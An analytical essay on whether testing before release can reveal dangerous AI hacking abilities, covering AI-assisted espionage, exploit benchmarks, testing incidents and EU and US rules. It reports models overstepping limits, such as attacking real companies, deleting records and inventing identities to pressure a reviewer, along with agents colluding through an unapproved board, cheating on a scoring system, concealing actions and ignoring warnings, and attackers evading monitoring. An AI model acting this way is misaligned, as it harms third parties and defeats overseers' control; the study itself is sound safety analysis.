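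Attackers have one advantage that is harder to match, the variety of their targets. Real companies have old software, odd configurations and security products that vendors keep updating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malicious programs. When a product detected one, the agents altered the program until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders have long slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, and Anthropic thinks this kind of automation could let attackers adapt faster than defenders can respond. The Carnegie Mellon networks had no active defences, so tests on them could not have revealed this behaviour.

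The same group targeted more than 20 organisations and spent several days working out the design of a military drone's vision system from stolen software. A tester listing hacking tasks might easily have left that one out. Of the misuse cases, this one best supports premise 3, because the attackers brought problems that standard tests did not contain. But the variety came from one determined group with many targets. Once someone has thought of a problem, a developer can build a test for it, for example by adding commercial security products to a simulated network.

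The number of users matters more once a method has spread. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the method it had documented in the 2025 campaign had reached every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the scaffold. This spread raises the share of users who can bring out the ability and the amount of harm they can do. It contributes less to discovery, because by then the developer already knows what the model can do.

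### In use before it is known

People can use an ability for some time before the developer learns of it, and the public may learn of it later still. According to House Committee on Homeland Security records, Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The attackers could have been using the model against real organisations for longer than that without Anthropic knowing, since there may have been earlier activity it couldn't confirm. The public heard about the campaign on November 13, roughly two months after Anthropic detected it.

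Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring how people used Claude. An automated system flagged suspicious activity, and people then investigated. According to the company's report, Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. A group that attacked one target slowly might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The group was not going to report its discovery, and its members had gone to considerable trouble to hide where their requests came from.

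Attackers can be selective about what they disclose. One criminal described in the 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies, after breaking into both and extorting them. Although the attacker had a financial reason to report the flaws, they had no reason to tell Anthropic how useful Claude had been.

Monitoring can also fail when an attacker uses a stolen access key, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, at least until the pattern of use reveals the theft. In another case from that report, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

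It can take the public much longer to find out. Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so readers learned of the earliest ones about nine months after they were stopped. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate, so some of the people who most needed to know may have heard sooner, but a customer deciding whether to trust the system card would not have.

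Monitoring that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In the 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce the models' usefulness to attackers. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred less restricted models or concealed what they were doing. How reassuring the finding is depends on what share of attacks the monitoring catches, which is as hard to measure as a red team's success rate because missed attacks aren't counted.

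When a model's weights are open, its developer can't monitor use because it receives no record of the prompts. At the congressional hearing, Graham warned that attacks using advanced Chinese models would be much harder to detect. Coates said that American companies can put safeguards into their own models but not into models that others control.

People may still discover such attacks by studying what happened to the victims. In July 2026, about two months before Anthropic published its account of the suspected Russian group, Microsoft's threat researchers described a method the group had used to steal data from hotel guests. Such investigators can examine the malicious programs and the stolen accounts, but they can't necessarily tell whether a person or a model did the work, or which model it was. If the attackers had used a model on their own machines, its developer might never have learned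 that it was good at this work.

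## Dangerous abilities found without wide use

In early 2026, Anthropic found without wide use that its Claude Mythos Preview was dangerously good at exploiting software flaws. Largely for that reason, the company kept the model off general sale and offered it only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. This is a counterexample to the strong reading of Amodei's argument, which holds that nobody can know about a dangerous ability until hundreds of thousands of people have used the model.

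### How Anthropic found the ability

According to Anthropic's system card, early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general, but Anthropic was not specifically expecting it to be good at hacking. By April 7, six weeks after staff began using an early version, testers had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A month earlier, the company had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

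Anthropic had unintentionally made the kind of model Amodei worried about in 2023. But it found out within weeks, when only its staff and a few outside testers and partners had used the model.

The testers' method was simple. They gave the model a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it work. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in the last two rows, which come from tests that university researchers developed after the announcement.

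| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Programs taken over completely, in a test on about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that let the model run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited in the intended way, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The Firefox figures probably overstate Mythos Preview's ability, because the test left out some of the browser's defences and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, it still did better than earlier models.

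Standard tests would have shown much less of Mythos Preview's ability. Anthropic ran 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set, and the model solved each one on all ten attempts. Cheng and colleagues say no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure the model when Anthropic announced it. The company's testers therefore looked for unreported flaws in real software. This also avoided the problem of memorised answers, since a flaw that nobody knows about can't be in the training data.

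They also made many attempts. One flaw they found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs on that system, which together cost nearly $20,000. If only one run in a thousand would find such a flaw, a tester who stopped after 50 runs would have had about a 5% chance of seeing it. Amodei is right in premise 2 of his argument that the number of attempts matters. In this case, though, the developer made those attempts itself by running many copies of the model.

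Outsiders had reason to be cautious about these results. Anthropic benefits commercially from seeming to have the most powerful model, and it could describe only a small fraction of the flaws, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. But it hired professionals to check a sample of 198 reports, and their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues also published digital fingerprints of some undisclosed findings, so that readers could later confirm that the company already had those findings.

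### How large the jump was

Some security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites AISI's finding that the two models were comparable and points out that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Those facts alone would suggest that Anthropic was restricting an ability the public could already get from a competitor.

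The most thorough outside review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

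Epoch AI offers two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate two strong models, and newer, harder tests showed a large gap. AISI tested Mythos Preview independently and also called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

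Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model exploits flaws, so the seven-month lead mainly reflects that skill. Epoch AI considered the evidence about finding flaws much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so much more money was going into the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to use them for it.

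The developers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and it may have had few flaws left to find. Still, we would expect this result if earlier models were already good at finding flaws and Mythos Preview was mainly better at exploiting them.

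### Whether smaller models already had part of the skill

AISLE, a security start-up, made a stronger version of this claim. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes testing small, cheap, publicly downloadable models on the same flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The models "recovered much of the same analysis". Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the expert-built system around a model rather than in the model.

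But AISLE had shown the models where to look. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another security company, tried existing models with less help. When it gave them the whole file containing a flaw, none of them found it correctly. When it gave them only the relevant function, a short section of the file, they came closer, but they succeeded reliably only when the prompt described how the flaw worked. Recognising a flaw from a description is much easier than finding it among thousands of lines of code, so Semgrep's results greatly weaken the evidence from Fort's first experiment.

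AISLE then ran a better test. According to its paper *System Over Model*, AISLE's scanning software can search an entire codebase without being told where to look. In repeated tests using very small models, the software detected one of Anthropic's main examples, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE also reports finding new flaws in FreeBSD that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. The new flaws are stronger evidence than the rediscovered one because nobody knew about them in advance.

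A scanner that detects a flaw is of little use if it also raises a huge number of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A scanner that always flags that function but also flags 2% of the harmless ones will produce about 200 false alarms along with the one real flaw, and someone has to check them all. Epoch AI thinks that a low rate of false alarms is one of Mythos Preview's real advantages, partly because a model that can write a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real. AISLE and Semgrep both sell security products, and AISLE has an obvious interest in showing that the system matters more than the model.

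If AISLE's later results hold up, part of the ability that alarmed Anthropic was already in models that anyone could download. This would support the weak reading of Amodei's argument, because the testing that people actually did had left a dangerous ability largely unnoticed. It would also count against premise 3, because specialists again made the discovery, and AISLE published its experiments only after Anthropic's announcement gave it a reason to. However, the dispute is about finding flaws. Neither side has shown small models writing exploits as Mythos Preview does, so Anthropic's discovery remains a counterexample to the strong reading.

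### What a day of testing missed

Anthropic was much less successful at anticipating how Mythos Preview would behave. Before allowing general use inside the company, it spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of check in parallel to see whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. In the weeks that followed, staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test, and it shut down all similar tests that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it publicly posted internal technical material against the user's wishes.

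Anthropic says its 24-hour review caught none of the most worrying conduct, which "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use". It gives several reasons. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate long working sessions on networked computers, where the problems arose. The worst behaviour was rare. The few people with access during the review could not supply the variety of situations that the model met later. The short deadline also encouraged reviewers to look for blatant failures.

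This is close to premise 2 of Amodei's argument, since ordinary use revealed behavior that the testers' attempts had not. But the users were Anthropic's own staff. The company's monitoring software detected clear cases of the model covering up what it had done, at a rate below one in a million coding sessions, so it must have examined more than a million sessions. A large developer can therefore observe its model a million times before release. Outside partners who tried the model on a small scale reported no serious incidents, which suggests that the volume of use and the monitoring both mattered.

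### Tests that reached the real world

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or companies. The largest incident was at OpenAI. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company investigating it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately on a hacking test communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents worked out a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it.

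People disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, said the attack was a surprise and called it "a major warning shot". According to the Los Angeles Times, California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that one possible cause of the attack is training in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the attack on eight of its ordinary models, and none of them attacked. A model it had deliberately trained in such settings attacked in 38% of runs. If OpenAI's agents had picked up a similar habit in training, a test of how well they could hack would not have revealed it.

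In an assessment of four cases of its own, Anthropic explains that an outside partner had built hacking tests in which the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Over seven runs, four models gained access to real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

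One of these incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its first search of its test records had missed it. A second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious as the four incidents. So developers can have evidence of dangerous conduct for months without knowing it, just as they can be slow to notice misuse by customers.

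Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and had also switched off the developers' hacking filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real harm, but it says that in several cases only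 human vigilance prevented it.

### Why the testers were surprised

Anthropic's explanation is that it had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and that the model could not solve within the rules. When the company built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, testers can find behaviour this common in a few runs of the right exercise, without wide use.

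AISI gives a different reason. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The staff expected agents to use the internet to download tools, not to approach strangers. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to finish within the agent's intended limits. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains what happened, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

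Testers in these cases were good at finding abilities that they made a serious effort to look for. Developers already listed hacking as a dangerous ability, and a team at Anthropic measured it regularly, so the team was unlikely to miss a sudden improvement even though it had not predicted one. The surprises came from conduct that nobody had built a test for, such as deceiving a stranger to finish an exercise. An ability that nobody had tested for could also come as a surprise, as GPT-3's ability to make websites did.

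The incidents were not entirely surprising, though. Anthropic had described milder reckless behaviour in Mythos Preview's system card in April, and it regards the later incidents as more severe forms of known problems. On July 21, a week before AISI's security team noticed anything wrong, AISI had reported that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that breaks the rules of a test to finish it might also break other rules. The testers had seen a mild form of the problem but underestimated how severe it could become.

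This case is fairly encouraging for Amodei's example of a model that is good at cyberattacks, because hacking is one of the first things testers look for. It is less encouraging for abilities in general. The known cases include abilities that testers found before release but not those that everyone has missed, so they make testing look better than it is. Anthropic also acknowledges that, late in its work on Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. The case refutes the claim that only wide use can reveal a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how often testing succeeds.

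### Making the tests safer

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests of a kind that it regularly runs before release, so a model can cause harm before the public uses it. Amodei said in his Senate testimony that broad deployment creates the risk. Testing can also create some of it, especially when testers remove the safeguards and provide the tools that a real attacker would have. Those same conditions make it reassuring when a model fails the test.

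AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. It stopped all related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Besides pausing its riskiest work, AISI is changing how it tests. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. In July, AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm after the fact. Now it will monitor tests as they run, with the ability to block actions that go too far. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and searching its past tests for similar behaviour.

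Simulations can replace some of the more dangerous tests. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, placed in a simulation, made unauthorised attempts to tamper with other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. No real person was at risk, but such results are hard to interpret because models may behave differently in a simulation than in real use. In Anthropic's version of the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

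## Rules that depend on tests before release

Amodei concludes that rules based on what developers know before release will miss some dangerous abilities. How much this matters depends on what a rule requires when tests find nothing. If a company may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, every dangerous ability the testers miss reaches the public. If the company must first give good evidence of safety, a missed ability reaches the public only when reviewers wrongly accept that evidence, but they may also block many harmless models. Some lawmakers would rather base rules on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training.

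Amodei still supports testing. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on June 10, 2026, calls for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, much as the US aviation regulator inspects aircraft before they fly. His proposal, like the Senate testimony, fits the weak reading of the argument.

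### Why hacking is a hard case

Defenders need the same skill as attackers, because someone has to find a flaw before it can be fixed, and a working exploit is the best proof that the flaw is real. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, sets up a process for identifying models with advanced hacking ability so that the government can examine them before release. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to those same models, which a ban on releasing them would prevent.

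Restricting harmful help is somewhat easier in biology than in software security. Blocking detailed help with making a pathogen has little effect on most users, but blocking help with finding software flaws hinders ordinary programmers, who often look for flaws in their own code.

Regulators also can't prevent hacking ability by forbidding companies to train for it. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which customers pay for. A rule that kept hacking ability low would probably have to keep programming ability low too, so the practical choice is usually who gets a model, when, and with what safeguards.

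### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, and to assess and reduce the risks they find.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

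Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber-offence. The Code defines cyber-offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. This covers models that make attacking much easier for people with little skill and models that make skilled attackers much more effective.

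The Code's requirements on elicitation address many of the ways a test can understate ability. Testers must use methods that reduce the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Suggested methods include changing the computing budget, scaffold and tools, rewording prompts and training the model further. Elicitation must fit the way people are expected to use the model, and must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. The requirement to match attackers is close to Barnett and Thiergart's condition for an upper bound on what attackers can do.

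A written requirement doesn't make the condition easier to meet. A developer can compare its scaffold with those that criminals are known to use, but not with one that an intelligence service has kept secret.

The Code deals with this uncertainty through a safety margin. Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin for the possibility that its tests understated the model's capabilities, that the model will improve after the assessment, or that its safeguards will work less well than expected. If any risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not release the model. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% in Meta's test and later 100% with Project Zero's scaffold. A developer that doubled every score to be cautious would have estimated only 10%.

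The developer makes this judgement itself, though the Code normally also requires it to use independent evaluators. The Commission can act if it disagrees. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### The American tests

In the United States, government staff examine models directly, and developers choose whether to take part. The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to create classified tests for hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the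 US electronic spying agency, decides which models cross it.

Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

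Thirty days is long enough to run many tests. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run through AISI's Zero Energy network took less than two days, and testers can run many copies at once. But a test of that kind took AISI five months to build, so the result depends heavily on which tests the government has ready when the model arrives.

On August 3, a White House official said that the tests were final. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no details about the measures or how the government would report results. The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. People briefed on those meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but doesn't clearly define either term.

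Companies were also told to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more informative because an early version can be much weaker than the final one, as the comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed. But by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. During the review, the framework reportedly limits employees' access to the model and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that earlier proposals often ignored such internal use.

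The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is odd from a safety point of view. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users, so any examination has to come before release. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and they would be unlikely to volunteer for tests by an American spy agency even if the framework covered them. American developers of open models have mixed feelings about the exclusion. It spares them a review, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models with the government's approval.

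The table compares the European and American rules. The American column combines the published order with what people briefed on the unpublished framework have told reporters.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General models above a computing threshold, and others the Commission designates | Closed models that the NSA's director finds to be above a classified threshold |
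| Who tests | The developer, normally with independent evaluators | Government officials |
| When | Before release and throughout the model's life | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Standard of elicitation | At least as good as the relevant attackers' | Not public |
| Formal consequence | Signatories may not release a model with unacceptable risk; the Commission can fine or recall | None in the order |

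The government has one good reason to keep its tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and attackers might learn which weaknesses most worried officials. But it could keep the questions secret and still publish how much effort its team put into elicitation and how often the team succeeds in eliciting an ability from models known to have it.

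In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises the related objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Liu suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already hold security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money.

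The government has become less open about AI testing. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the AI testing framework was still unpublished. A nonprofit sued for key documents, but the administration declined to release them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

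### A recall on disputed evidence

Trump's order cannot be used to require licences or approval before release. Ten days after he signed it, on June 12, the Commerce Department separately ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The department had probably relied on export control law, which the government had never used to control access to an AI model.

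David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards, which made a cyber weapon usable. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow gap, which let the model identify a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

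Sacks and Anthropic disagree largely about what to compare the model with. Sacks describes what Fable 5 could do once someone got past its safeguards, while Anthropic's reply is about how much that added to what attackers already had. Both could be largely right, and a rule based on tests would need to specify in advance which of these to measure. An absolute standard would identify a model as dangerous even when competitors sell something similar. A standard based on added danger would allow each company to match the others, so the general level of danger could keep rising even if no single release was responsible.

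The government later let both models return after working with Anthropic on their security, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites both episodes as evidence that the tests are voluntary in name only. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

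Critics with quite different politics make similar objections to the licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order had in effect created an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, was harsher, telling Nolan's readers that the arrangement was arbitrary and burdensome.

A law that requires tests before release could still be weak if it let developers proceed when the tests were late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make CAISI's tests mandatory. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore let models through before it had finished testing them. If developers had to wait for the tests instead,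 the same staff shortage would delay every model, including harmless ones.

### Thresholds and safety margins

AI companies had promised to act on test results before governments asked them to. Painter (2025), the policy director at METR, explains how their policies work in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. A company names an ability that it isn't yet ready to handle, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and says what protections it will need if a model acquires it. If a model acquires the ability before the protections are in place, the company is supposed to stop advancing the model's abilities until they are. Painter thinks this lets people who disagree about the pace of progress agree on a plan, since anyone who expects the ability never to arrive loses nothing by promising to prepare for it.

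OpenAI's policy of April 2025 has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a "High" model and while developing a "Critical" one. In August 2026, the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level.

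Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a numerical safety margin. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective computing power at which danger was expected to begin. A model just below the warning level at one test would therefore have about two-thirds of that computing power at the next, after a fourfold increase.

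The arithmetic works only if the company can predict ability from effective computing power, and for particular skills it often can't. The margin also has to cover everything attackers might add after release. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months to allow for better tools and further training, but a new scaffold can change a model's score much faster than that. Perhaps the margin for each task should depend on how much elicitation has improved scores on it in the past. Past results suggest that the margin for hacking would have to be very wide.

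Painter noticed in early 2025 that it was getting harder to set a test that a model would fail. METR had written research tasks meant to take a human expert eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Company reports also tended to describe what a model had done in tests without arguing that the results set an upper limit on what it could do. Painter expected that companies would increasingly have to rely on safeguards and monitoring, because they could no longer argue that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. That has largely happened for hacking, since no one could credibly argue that a model is too weak to be useful to attackers when it breaks into Zero Energy on every completed run.

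Some of these policies also let a company continue past its own threshold if it thinks competitors have already made the world dangerous, provided it first warns the authorities and the public. This exception is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little, but when several companies reason this way, each can cite the others as its reason to continue.

### Computing power and precursor traits

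A developer knows roughly how much computation training will take before it starts. For most language models, the number of arithmetic operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10²³. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's.

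Training compute can be calculated without drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and a model can't sandbag it, so the first premise of Amodei's argument doesn't apply. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well above the European threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 came out five months later. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the same formula its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. By DeepSeek's own measurements, V3 completed 42% of a standard set of software repairs, against 24.5% for the Llama model. If hacking skill grows out of programming skill, V3 was the more worrying model, even though it fell below the threshold.

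The count also leaves out most of what happens after training. Neither a better scaffold nor a larger token budget adds to it. Lowering the threshold would catch more efficient models, but it would also burden many developers whose models are harmless.

Computing power is more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to forbid. The AI Act uses it this way. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Amodei's 2026 proposal is similar, with mandatory tests and outside audits for models above a computing threshold, according to a summary from Fudan University. A rough measure is good enough for choosing which models to test, provided that the tests are good.

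Another approach is to ban systems with certain traits before anyone has shown that they can do harm. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Banning precursors makes sense if the final ability would be too dangerous to test for, since regulators would act on an earlier warning sign.

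A list of traits can avoid Amodei's problem if the traits are features of a system's design, such as whether it can change its own parameters, because an inspector can check these by reading the code and the company's records. If a trait is an ability, testers have to look for it and can miss it, as they can any other ability. Broad traits also risk covering systems people already use, and the magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A narrow list would avoid this, but companies could design around it.

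### Who has to prove what

If tests can never show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a law requiring proof of its absence would block every release. If the law instead required proof of danger to block a release, models with undetected dangerous abilities would be allowed. In practice, either law would rely on probabilities, and a hypothetical example shows how much would then depend on the quality of the tests.

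Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a testing team detects it in 80% of the models that have it. The team finds 16 of the dangerous models and misses 4. Those 4 pass along with the 80 harmless models, so a model that passes has a 4 in 84 chance of being dangerous, or about 4.8%. A regulator that blocks only models proven dangerous will allow all 84 to be released, including the 4 dangerous ones. If it instead requires the chance of danger to be below 1%, it will block all 84, of which 80 are harmless.

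Now suppose that the team finds the ability 97% of the time. It then misses 0.6 dangerous models on average, and the chance that a model with a clean record is dangerous falls to about 0.7%, so the strict regulator will allow every model with a clean record to be released. The same legal standard can therefore block everything or very little, depending on how often testers find the ability, and laboratories almost never report that rate.

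Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made perhaps the strongest case for putting the burden on developers in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They discuss AI systems trained to plan over long periods in pursuit of a reward. A sufficiently capable system of this kind might behave well in a test because it recognised the test. Testers could make the test convincing by giving the system a real opportunity to do harm, but then the test itself would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no test of such a system is both safe and informative, and that governments should not let anyone build such a system. The incidents of July 2026, in which models under test attacked real organisations, have made this dilemma look less theoretical.

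The argument for demanding near-certainty is strongest for systems that might deceive testers, and weaker for a model that would hack only when asked. Testers of Mythos Preview found its hacking ability within weeks by asking it to hack. Demanding near-certainty for such a model would give up large benefits, including to defenders, because of a problem that nobody has yet seen occur unprompted.

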